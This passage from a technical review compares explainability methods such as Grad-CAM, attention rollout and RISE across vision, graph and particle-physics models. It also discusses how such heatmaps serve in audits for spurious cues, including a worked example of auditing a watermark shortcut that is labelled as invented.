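Agreement between a surrogate and its agent can be high for trivial reasons. One of the agents in the 2026 study always chose the same action, so every surrogate matched it perfectly. A high average can also hide disagreement in the few states that decide an episode. In a spacecraft-landing game, a decision tree agreed with one agent in 78.0 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of its reward. A logistic regression agreed in only 73.0 per cent of states but earned 198.4 per cent of the agent's reward. Because it landed better than the agent it was supposed to explain, it may be a poor guide to that agent's mistakes.

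Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. Equal reward is not enough for an audit either, since the CoinRun agent and a coin-seeking agent would earn the same reward on the training levels. A tree can also be hard to understand despite its simple form. The rules for the Atari games refer to 16 unnamed features from a convolutional network, such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81", and the auditor must still find out what feature 13 represents.

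## Comparisons of the methods under the same tests

Most of the experiments so far compared explanation methods on one kind of model. An auditor who can influence the choice of model also needs to know how combinations of model and method compare. Four studies from 2026 compared such combinations, three on image classifiers and one on models from particle physics.

### The native-readout hypothesis

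In May 2026, Jia and colleagues proposed that an explanation is more faithful the more directly it reads the parts of the model that make the decision. They call this the native-readout hypothesis. Rollout reads the attention matrices that carry information to the class token, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients. The two methods also differ in detail, because rollout scored patches of 4 by 4 pixels in this study and Grad-CAM scored a much coarser grid. The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

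1. Methods that read the model's own routing of information get better deletion and insertion scores than methods that approximate it.
2. The ranking of models by faithfulness does not depend on their accuracy.
3. The ranking stays the same when training starts from other random seeds.
4. The differences between models shrink when one model-agnostic method explains all of them.
5. A transformer that keeps a spatial grid suits Grad-CAM better than rollout.

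Swin is the test case for the prediction about spatial grids. It ends in a spatial grid, which Grad-CAM needs, but it has no class token for rollout to use, and its windowed attention does not connect every patch to every other. Jia and colleagues therefore paired it with Grad-CAM, as they did the two convolutional networks. They argue that the choice of method should depend on where the classifier gets its information, not on whether the layers below use convolution or attention.

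### Results on wafer maps

The main experiment used 172,950 labelled wafer maps in nine classes, and about 85 per cent of the maps had no defect pattern. The researchers trained each model from scratch with three seeds and split the data so that no manufacturing lot appeared in both the training and test sets. One Swin run failed to learn the task, so they replaced its seed. For each seed, they ran the deletion test on 198 maps, 22 from each class.

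The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better. The first column of numbers averages three seeds, and the others come from one seed per model. The last column shows results when pixels are replaced with a blurred copy instead of zeros.

| Model and matched method | Matched method | Random order | RISE | Matched method, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
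| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Rollout on the vision transformer had by far the lowest area of the matched methods. It also had the highest insertion area, at 0.693 compared with 0.480 to 0.534 for the others. It ranked first in eight of the nine defect classes, and the ranking of the models was the same for every seed.

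This result is less impressive because, as the random-order column shows, Grad-CAM was barely better than a random ranking of pixels on two models and slightly worse on the third. The experiment therefore mostly compares a working heatmap with three that hardly work. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes.

The size of the grid is a likely cause. Swin's last grid has only 2 by 2 cells for a wafer map of 64 by 64 pixels, and standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink the image just as much. With four cells, Grad-CAM can rank the quarters of a wafer but cannot pick out a scratch. The study did not test earlier layers with finer grids, so its results may apply more to Grad-CAM on very small images than to gradients in general.

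The vision transformer's lower accuracy probably does not explain its advantage. It was the weakest classifier, with an F1 score, averaged over the classes, of 0.747, compared with 0.792 for Swin and about 0.85 for the convolutional networks. Low confidence alone can shrink a deletion area, but removing pixels in random order gave the transformer about the same area as the other models. Its advantage also remained on the 140 maps that all four models classified correctly.

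However, the study does not establish that faithfulness and accuracy are unrelated. Ranking the four models by F1 score gives the exact reverse of their ranking by deletion area, which would happen by chance once in 24 times.

Patch size is harder to rule out. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the vision transformer as a control and got a deletion area of 0.492, no better than random. They concluded that the advantage came from rollout, not the small patches. But one of their figures shows a blank Grad-CAM heatmap for this model, which suggests a technical problem, because the patch vectors after the last layer get no gradient. A blank heatmap ranks pixels arbitrarily, so it would score about the same as random. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by taking the gradients at the input to the last transformer block.

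A more informative control used only the last layer's attention from the class token, with the same patches. It gave an area of 0.367, compared with 0.211 for the full rollout, so combining the layers helped a great deal at a fixed patch size. The study did not include a vision transformer with larger patches, which would have tested the effect of patch size directly.

### Where the hypothesis fails

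RISE beat the matched method on every wafer model, with deletion areas of 0.091 to 0.130. It does not use the model's internals, so a method can score well without access to them. Its masks used a coarse grid of 8 by 8 cells, so fine detail is not necessary either. The narrow range confirms the prediction that using the same method on every model would shrink the differences between them. Jia and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a guide to which methods suit a model, and accept that it does not guarantee those methods are the best.

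Blurring pixels instead of zeroing them removed the transformer's advantage. The ResNet ranked first and the two transformers last, though the earlier order did not exactly reverse. The researchers suggest that a blurred cluster of defects remains partly visible, which penalises a heatmap that correctly picks out a small cluster. They prefer zeros for wafer maps because zero is the code for the empty background, whereas photographs have no such natural value.

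The results fit the hypothesis less well on MVTec, a collection of photographs of products such as carpets and transistors. The models started from ImageNet-pretrained weights and only had to tell good items from defective ones. The test used 200 images of defective items and one seed. Overlap is the area shared by the heatmap and the marked defect, divided by the total area they cover.

| Model and matched method | Deletion, matched method | Deletion, RISE | Overlap, matched method |
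|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Rollout had the worst deletion area of the matched methods but the best overlap with the defects. Jia and colleagues conclude that the transformer's attention covered the defects without ranking the pixels that mattered most to the model. The overlap score also favours broad coverage, because they cut each heatmap at its median, which counted about half the image as highlighted. If a defect covers 10 per cent of the image, even a perfect heatmap scores only 0.2.

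RISE did badly on most of these models, and finer masks did not consistently help. The researchers suspect that pretraining gave the models very different internal features. A simpler explanation, which they do not discuss, may be that a blanked-out patch on a product can itself look like a defect, so the model's score for "defective" may stay high whatever the tester removes. The insertion areas were also high, between 0.79 and 0.94, as one would expect if the model classifies most incomplete images as defective. If so, deletion scores on this dataset are of little use for judging any of the heatmaps.

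Grad-CAM beat RISE on Swin and both convolutional networks, while RISE beat rollout on the vision transformer. This is the study's best evidence that the spatial grid matters more than the use of attention, but it is indirect because there is no rollout result for Swin.

### Thirteen methods on eight image models

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a broader comparison of 13 methods on eight pretrained models, using 1,000 photographs. The models were ResNet-50 and seven transformers, some of which also use convolutions. Two of the transformers were EfficientViT models, which use linear attention, a formula that omits the softmax and needs less computation.

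The localisation score was how often the brightest pixel of a heatmap fell inside a box around the object. The methods ranked quite differently by this score on different models. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT it was only 0.17. A ranking of methods on a convolutional network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on a transformer.

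The table shows some of the scores. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image. The outline score is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside the object's exact outline. The study did not compute this score for the attention-based methods.

| Method and score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, box | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
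| Grad-CAM, outline | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++, box | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM++, outline | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| VarGrad, box | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| VarGrad, outline | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Rollout, box | – | 0.64 | – | – |
| AttnLRP, box | – | 0.83 | – | – |

The box score saturates because it is too easy. The boxes covered 59 per cent of the image on average and were usually near the centre, so a random pixel landed inside about 61 per cent of the time. A heatmap that always highlights the middle of the image can score close to 1 without following the shape of any object. The outline score avoids this problem, since a random heatmap scores 0.18 and no method scored above 0.60. Grad-CAM had a perfect box score on Swin, but only about half of the heatmap's value fell on the object. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on the outline score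 for five of the eight models.

Grad-CAM localises poorly on EfficientViT by both scores. The EfficientViT models still end in a 7-by-7 grid, so a missing grid can't explain the result. The researchers attribute it to linear attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every cell. In 20 images, the activations in EfficientViT's last grid were much more even than those in Swin's. But Grad-CAM did well on ViT-B/16, which also mixes information globally, so global mixing cannot be the whole explanation. The models also differ in size and training. EfficientViT may also use the background more than the other models do, so a heatmap that falls off the object is not necessarily unfaithful.

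Rollout was defined only on ViT-B/16, because the other six transformers have no class token. AttnLRP was also limited to ViT-B/16, because the published software has no rules for windowed or linear attention. On that model, rollout's brightest pixel fell inside the box 64 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance.

However, rollout was very stable. The researchers altered each image slightly three times and recorded the largest change in the heatmap. Rollout scored 0.090, the lowest value in the study, compared with 0.926 for AttnLRP and 1.939 for Grad-CAM on the same model. But rollout's heatmaps were nearly flat, and a flat heatmap can be stable without explaining anything.

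The main faithfulness measure did not separate the methods. No method ranked consistently higher than the others across the models in a statistical test (p = 0.57). The measure removes 224 random pixels at a time, repeats this 20 times, and correlates the removed pixels' total scores with the change in the model's output. An image has 50,176 pixels, so each removal affects less than half a per cent of it. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically vary by about 0.23 around zero, and the scores for single images varied by about that much. Methods could still differ on a particular model, and larger removals might have given a clearer result.

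The study also timed every method on one graphics processor:

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 24 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 27 ms |
| Rollout (ViT-B/16 only) | 41 ms |
| AttnLRP (ViT-B/16 only) | 57 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 480 ms |
| RISE | 670 ms |
| LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the image | 1.5 s |
| Occlusion, which slides a blank patch over the image | 11 s |

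At these speeds, 1,000 images take about half a minute with Grad-CAM, 11 minutes with RISE and three hours with occlusion. RISE is therefore too slow for live display in many systems but fast enough for an audit.

### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted one, in which the weight of position (i, j) is

α = D₂ / (2·D₂ + S·D₃)

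Here D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the activation at that position, and S is the sum of all activations in the feature map. If the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel, α becomes very large and can change sign. For example, if D₂ = 0.5 and S·D₃ = −0.9, α is 5. If S·D₃ falls slightly to −1.1, α becomes −5.

Nishankar and colleagues argue that such cancellation is common under global softmax attention, where every patch influences the class score through the same softmax. In models with local attention, fewer terms interact and the denominator stays further from zero. The results fit this explanation. In a rerun on 100 images, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were equally stable on Swin. On ViT-B/16, the median change in the heatmap was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, and one image reached 523. On MaxViT, which also mixes information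 across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ gave no usable heatmap for 78 of the 100 images. The researchers did not measure the denominators, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Grad-CAM's results also depended on the software. Its average change on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main experiment and 0.27 in the rerun, which used different code and handled the target layer differently. When an auditor compares published stability scores, the differences may therefore reflect the software as much as the methods.

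### Why the two benchmarks disagree about rollout

Rollout does well on a deletion test of faithfulness in the wafer study and poorly on a localisation score in the larger benchmark. The two results are compatible, because a method can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

Rollout's performance depends heavily on the choice of score. It had the best overlap on the photographs of defective products but was near chance on the box score in the other study. A heatmap with moderately high values across the whole defect does well on overlap, while the box score depends only on the brightest pixel. If that pixel is an attention sink in the background, rollout fails the box test even when it also highlights the object. Neither study checked for attention sinks, but the wafer heatmaps had recurring bright spots near the wafer's edge.

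The two studies also measured stability differently. Jia and colleagues rotated the wafer maps by up to 15 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels, then compared each new heatmap with the original. This test lowers a heatmap's score even when the heatmap correctly follows a moving defect. Rollout's average stability was 0.845, within the other methods' range of 0.834 to 0.893, so it had no clear advantage.

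Pretraining may also affect how well rollout performs. Rollout did well on a transformer trained from scratch on wafer maps, but it had a worse deletion area than RISE on the pretrained transformer for product photographs. On ViT-B/16, which was also pretrained, rollout got the lowest score of all 13 methods on Nishankar and colleagues' other faithfulness measure, and RISE got the highest. The differences on that measure were small and unreliable, but they give no reason to expect the wafer result to hold for pretrained models.

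### Agreement with human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, October 2026) compared heatmaps with recordings of where people looked. The recordings came from 25 non-experts classifying birds, one radiologist reading chest X-rays, and 20 people freely viewing faces. None of the models were trained on this data. The study included Vision Mamba, which processes image patches in sequence and carries a running state forward instead of using attention. The study did not test attention rollout. The table shows the average correlation between heatmaps and gaze on test images. ScoreCAM is the gradient-free variant of Grad-CAM.

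| Model and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, ScoreCAM | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Vision transformer, LRP | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba, LRP | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

These numbers measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Stefani and colleagues say that resembling human attention does not make a model or method better. The comparison also changes both the model and the method, so it cannot show which one causes a difference. Grad-CAM may have had an advantage because its heatmaps come from a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells, compared with 28 by 28 for the transformer's heatmaps) and are smooth, like the gaze maps.

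The conclusion about X-rays depends on which score is used. Vision Mamba came first on a measure of how similar two distributions are, with 0.82 out of 1, although its correlation with gaze was close to zero. Stefani and colleagues interpret this as the map highlighting the right place with the wrong intensity. But if both maps were concentrated in the same region, they would also correlate. Two maps that spread their weight over most of the image can be similar even if they are uncorrelated. For example, (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) over four cells have a similarity of about 0.99 on this measure and a correlation of zero.

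The same problem affects their claim that freezing a transformer's pretrained layers makes its explanations of X-rays more meaningful. Freezing raised the similarity to gaze from 0.48 to 0.65, but the correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04. Accuracy also fell, from 81.3 to 73.8 per cent.

### Graph explainers in particle physics

*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (Patel and Ganguly, 2026) compares GNNExplainer, GNNShap and Grad-CAM on models that classify jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The models identify whether a jet came from a top quark, a Higgs boson, or an ordinary quark or gluon. In each jet's graph, a node represents one particle splitting into two. GNNShap computes Shapley values with the edges as players, and Grad-CAM here averages gradients over nodes instead of image cells.

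Patel and Ganguly tested two graph networks, LundNet and ParticleNet, and an attention-based model called Particle Transformer. For each explanation, they took an importance-weighted average of the splittings' properties and correlated it with quantities that physicists already use to recognise jets. For top-quark jets, GNNShap gave the strongest correlations on LundNet and Particle Transformer, while Grad-CAM gave the strongest on ParticleNet. They suggest that edge scores are less meaningful for ParticleNet because it rebuilds its graph in every layer.

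They conclude that the best method depends on the architecture. Their results suggest that it also depends on the class, since GNNExplainer had the strongest correlations for Higgs jets on LundNet. But agreement with known physics does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model, as in the power-grid study. The authors acknowledge that even a high correlation does not prove that the model computes the physical quantity.

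Patel and Ganguly also tested the effect of removing the most important edges. When GNNShap selected the edges for Particle Transformer, removing them destroyed the model's confidence for most Higgs and top-quark jets but hardly affected it for ordinary jets. They explain that one or two energetic splittings identify the heavier particles, while a model classifies a jet as ordinary when such splittings are absent, so no small set of edges is necessary for that prediction.

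This is plausible, but a poor explanation of an ordinary jet would give the same result. Removing random edges for comparison would help distinguish these two possibilities, and the paper proposes a similar check for future work. All the jets came from one set of simulations, so the explanations might change with different simulation software or real data.

### What each method reads and can show

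None of these studies supports a single ranking of methods for all models. The information each method uses sets clearer limits on what an auditor can learn from it.

| Architecture | Method | What it reads | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, or transformer with a final spatial grid | Grad-CAM | feature maps and their average gradients | roughly where the evidence for a class lies | fine detail, which feature the model found there, or how regions combine |
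| Vision transformer with a class token | Attention rollout | attention weights from all layers | which patches the class token may have drawn on | evidence for one class over another, or what the heads do separately |
| Transformer with standard softmax attention | AttnLRP | the whole computation, backwards from the class score | evidence for and against a class | a unique division of credit |
| Transformer | Head ablation | the output after removing a head | whether the model needs that head | the head's full role if other parts compensate |
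| Graph neural network | GNNExplainer | gradients for masks over edges and node features | a small subgraph that preserves the prediction | whether the subgraph is necessary, or whether the model uses the edges at all |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | Heatmap suited to its encoder | the network at a single step | what affects the current action or value estimate | the effect on the rest of the episode |
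| Reinforcement-learning agent | Closed-loop test | outcomes of episodes with altered observations | which observations success depends on | how the network uses them |
| Any image classifier | RISE | outputs for randomly masked images | which regions affect the output under that masking | the internal mechanism, or the effect of other fill values |

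## Using the methods in a safety audit

An auditor who suspects a particular cue can change it and see whether the prediction changes. A heatmap would be most useful when the auditor has no specific cue in mind, because it might reveal one that nobody thought to test. Researchers have planted cues in training data to test whether heatmaps reveal them.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

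To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they took cue-free images that the model assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured how often the prediction switched to the marked class. This rate is the model's spurious score. They classified models scoring above 0.85 as spurious and models scoring below 0.1 for every cue and class as normal.

The table shows how similar the heatmaps were for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. A score of 1 means identical images, and the paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The ideal heatmap highlights only the tag.

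| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal model on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag both in models that relied on it and in models that did not. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal heatmap slightly better on the normal model (0.76) than on the spurious one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

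Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that heatmaps of untagged images would not alert an auditor. Only the Guided Backpropagation result clearly supports this, since the other three methods gave quite different heatmaps for the two models. But an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the model to compare with, and a difference between two heatmaps does not reveal its cause.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not been told about possible cues gave the spurious model a median of 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps and 4 with no explanation. The heatmaps may have made these participants a little more cautious, but the participants did not reject the model. The only median below 3 came from people who knew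 about the possible cues and saw scores for named concepts, including the cue.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and reached more favourable conclusions about some methods. Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs using three training sets. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did. The table shows how well each model separated the classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

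| Training images | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: watermark on half of each | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first model clearly used the watermark as a shortcut, since its score fell by 0.133 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, but the heatmaps barely showed this. All five attribution methods gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever images the model had been trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

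When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, the models were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods now gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly respond to conspicuous features of the image and hardly to what the model learned. That may be too strong, because highlighting a watermark could be faithful to the model. A model trained with uninformative watermarks may have to process them to recognise the animal underneath, and a watermark may disrupt the predictions of a model that has never seen one. The researchers also used absolute values, which removes the difference between evidence for and against a class. Even so, an auditor cannot conclude from a highlighted watermark that the model uses it as a shortcut.

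Neither study tested Grad-CAM, which has a more basic limit. Like other heatmaps of single images, it can only highlight what is in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training images and then applied Grad-CAM to a misclassified test image without the patch, so the heatmap could not reveal the patch.

### Looking for patterns across many images

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) may reveal cues that are easy to miss in a single heatmap. It computes an attribution map for every image and groups similar maps. A person then works out what each group has in common. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on nine datasets with known cues. SpRAy was consistently accurate only for simple synthetic squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background,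 and it gave no usable groups on four of the datasets.

One of the harder cues was a watermark that appeared on every portrait but varied in opacity. SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the rare combinations of class and watermark, but only six belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand after trying many settings.

Some of SpRAy's failures might interest an auditor. It grouped tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and it often grouped portraits by background colour. The researchers were looking for other cues, so they counted these results as errors. An auditor with no particular suspicion would want to know about the black bar, but would still have to test whether the model used it.

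*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into named segments, such as sky or grass, and tabulates the average score of each. In its tests, this revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. A cue would be harder to find if the segmentation did not separate it from its surroundings.

Other recent methods require the auditor to name the attribute they suspect the model is using. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, train two additional models, one to predict a sensitive attribute and one to do the original task on balanced data. If the audited model's heatmap resembles the attribute model's, even after accounting for what both share with the balanced model, the audited model may be using the attribute. Grouping the results by image revealed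 several patterns within one dataset, some with much higher error rates. An average over all images would have hidden these patterns.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) warns against the common audit shortcut of checking whether a concept can be decoded from a model's internal activations. A model may encode the type of scanner without using it, or the concept may merely correlate with the outcome. The paper also notes that an explanation can only be as good as the list of concepts it starts from.

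*Hide and Seek* (2026) may help when that list lacks the cue. It trained a series of models that relied increasingly on a planted shortcut, and measured how important real concepts in the image were to each model. The method's scores tracked the shift on both datasets, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. Unusually low scores for all the expected concepts could therefore be a warning sign, although an auditor with a single model has no such series for comparison.

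### Graph models with a known bias

*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* planted a bias in the MixMotif graph dataset. Each graph combines a motif (a cycle, a house or a grid) with a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the model must name the motif. In the biased training set, each motif came with its usual base 80 per cent of the time, so the model could use the base as a shortcut. The table shows how well the explanations separated the motif's edges from the other edges, with a score of 0.5 equal to chance.

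| | Clean model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unbiased graphs | 98.2% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy on biased graphs | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| PGExplainer, score for the motif | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| PGExplainer with alignment, score for the motif | 0.795 | 0.266 |

Ordinary PGExplainer highlighted the motif slightly more in the biased model, so its explanations would have reassured an auditor. The aligned version also requires the subgraph to produce internal vectors similar to those of the whole graph, and its explanations changed sharply. Nobody knows the correct explanation for the biased model. It must still have used the motifs to some extent, because the base alone would give only about 33 per cent accuracy on unbiased graphs. The bias was already evident from the accuracy figures alone.

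Graph explainers also performed poorly in an earlier security application. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021) tested twelve methods on three models that look for security flaws in program code. They removed the highest-scored nodes and measured how far accuracy fell. On one model, eleven of the twelve methods did worse than a random ranking.

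Many explanations gave most of the importance to the root nodes, which sit at the top of the graph and contain little information about any particular flaw. Yet removing those nodes lowered accuracy by only 8, 5 and 0 per cent on the three models. Ganz and colleagues suspect that the bias towards root nodes came from the explanations rather than the models. An auditor who trusted the explanations could have wrongly rejected a model for relying on root nodes.

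### What access each method needs

The choice of method often depends on what the developer is willing to share.

| Access | What the auditor can run |
|---|---|
| Predicted labels only | adding or removing a suspected cue and counting changed predictions |
| Labels and confidences | also RISE, occlusion, and deletion and insertion tests |
| Attention matrices | attention rollout and attention flow |
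| Feature maps and their gradients | Grad-CAM and HiResCAM |
| Gradients for edges | GNNExplainer |
| Attention matrices and their gradients | gradient-weighted relevance |
| Weights and all activations | AttnLRP, GNN-LRP, and randomising the weights |
| Permission to change activations during a run | head ablation and feature tracing |
| A simulator and control of the agent's observations | closed-loop tests |

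Auditors who are allowed to retrain the model, or at least to see its training data, can run further checks, such as counting how often a suspected cue occurs in each class.

An auditor who can only send inputs and read labels can still measure the spurious score. If the auditor adds a cue to 300 images and no prediction changes, the true rate of change for similar images is probably below 1 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3 divided by the number of images). This test takes 600 queries, fewer than RISE with 4,000 masks needs for a single image.

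Query access is much less useful for finding causes. The auditor can learn that a hospital tag changes the diagnosis, but not which layer or head carries the information, and will miss any cue that nobody tests. The auditor also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one in use.

Even with full access, the explanation has to come from the version of the model being audited. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trained a separate network to produce heatmaps for a vision transformer, then retrained the transformer on images in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle. The heatmap network, trained only on the old version, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. It highlighted the circle only after it was adjusted to the new version for up to five steps.

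Models can also be trained to produce misleading explanations, so the auditor has to choose and run the methods instead of relying on the developer's heatmaps.

### A worked audit of a suspected watermark

Suppose a factory uses a ResNet-50 to sort photographs of metal parts into "sound" and "defective". Many of the defective parts in the training set came from one supplier, whose photographs have a translucent logo in the corner. The auditor suspects that the model has learned to treat the logo as a sign of a defect. The numbers in this example are invented.

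The auditor first writes down a testable claim, its threshold and the methods, before looking at any results. The claim is that adding the logo to photographs of sound parts increases the share the model calls defective by at most 2 percentage points more than adding a plain mark of the same size, position and brightness does. The plain mark lets the auditor tell a response to the logo from a response to any unfamiliar mark.

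The developer provides the weights, so the auditor can use Grad-CAM. The method suits this network, which ends by averaging its feature maps. The last convolutional layer is the natural choice for computing the heatmaps, and the target is the logit for "defective". The auditor uses 50 photographs of defect-free parts with the logo added, because a real defect could also lead the model to classify a part as defective.

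The logo covers 4 of the 49 cells in the heatmap. These cells hold 30 per cent of the heatmap's total value when the image contains the logo and 11 per cent when it contains the plain mark instead. Randomising the network's weights changes the heatmaps, so they depend on what the model learned. These results support the suspicion, but they are not conclusive given the cat and dog experiment.

RISE provides a check that does not use the model's internals. The auditor runs it on the same photographs, filling the masked areas first with zeros and then with a blurred copy of the photograph, and repeats each run with three sets of random masks. The logo gets the highest scores in 41 photographs with zeros and in 38 with blur. If the two fills had given conflicting results, the auditor would have had to report that and rely on the direct test.

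For that test, the auditor takes 400 photographs of sound parts that the model classifies correctly. The model classifies 92 of them as defective with the logo (23 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 points) and 8 with the plain mark (2 per cent). The difference is 21 points, so the claim fails.

Missed defects are more dangerous than false alarms, though false alarms cost money. The supplier still has the original photographs of 200 defective parts from before it added the logo. The model finds 190 of the defects with the logo and only 150 without it. If the supplier stopped adding the logo, the model would therefore miss about one defect in four, and its accuracy on the usual test set would not reveal this.

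This model's spurious score of 0.23 lies between the limits that Adebayo and colleagues used for normal and spurious models. They chose those limits to get clear cases for an experiment. An auditor should instead set the threshold by the harm a wrong prediction could do.

The auditor should repeat the direct test with the logo in other positions and at other opacities. If no predictions had changed, the auditor should have concluded that the logo had no effect in the versions tested, even if the heatmaps had highlighted it. After the developer retrains the model, the auditor has to run the whole audit again, because the new model may have learned a different shortcut.

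### Reporting the result

Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist in 2026 for studies that use attribution methods. It is a proposal and not an agreed standard. For the watermark audit, the entries could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | ResNet-50, with its version and training data; logit for "defective" (Grad-CAM) and its probability (RISE); single photographs |
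| Features and display | Grad-CAM: 7-by-7 cells, enlarged to the image, negative values set to zero; RISE: pixels |
| Reference | Grad-CAM: none; RISE: zeros, then a blurred copy |
| Meaning of absence | RISE hides random regions, with each cell of a 7-by-7 grid kept half the time |
| Path or sampling | no path; independent random masks |
| Mathematical guarantees | Grad-CAM's cells add up to the logit without its constant term, before negative values are removed; RISE has no such guarantee |
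| Computation and randomness | 4,000 masks per photograph, three seeds, with the variation between them |
| Sanity check | Grad-CAM heatmaps change when the weights are randomised |
| Faithfulness and stability | deletion areas with both fill values; largest change in the heatmap after small shifts of the photograph |
| Known problems | coarse grid; possible highlighting of any conspicuous mark; unfamiliar images after masking |

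The choice of layer can change a Grad-CAM heatmap completely, but the checklist has no separate entry for it, so the auditor should add one. The report should also describe the direct test, including the number of photographs, the control mark and the threshold. Jia and colleagues recommend that companies publish faithfulness scores and a model-agnostic comparison with any heatmap they use in production.

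The random seed can affect GNNExplainer's explanations as well as the masks in RISE. In one example from the MixMotif paper, GNNExplainer explained the positive rating of a film review with the words "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in another. The review said that the film would not win any academy awards. An auditor who ran the method once could have reported either explanation.

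If two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that they explain the same output, use the same features and reference, and have run for long enough. Until these checks are done, the disagreement is not evidence about the methods themselves.

### Law and official guidance

European rules describe what an explanation should achieve but don't prescribe a technique such as heatmaps or attention analysis. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to identify who needs an explanation and to document the methods that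 provide it.

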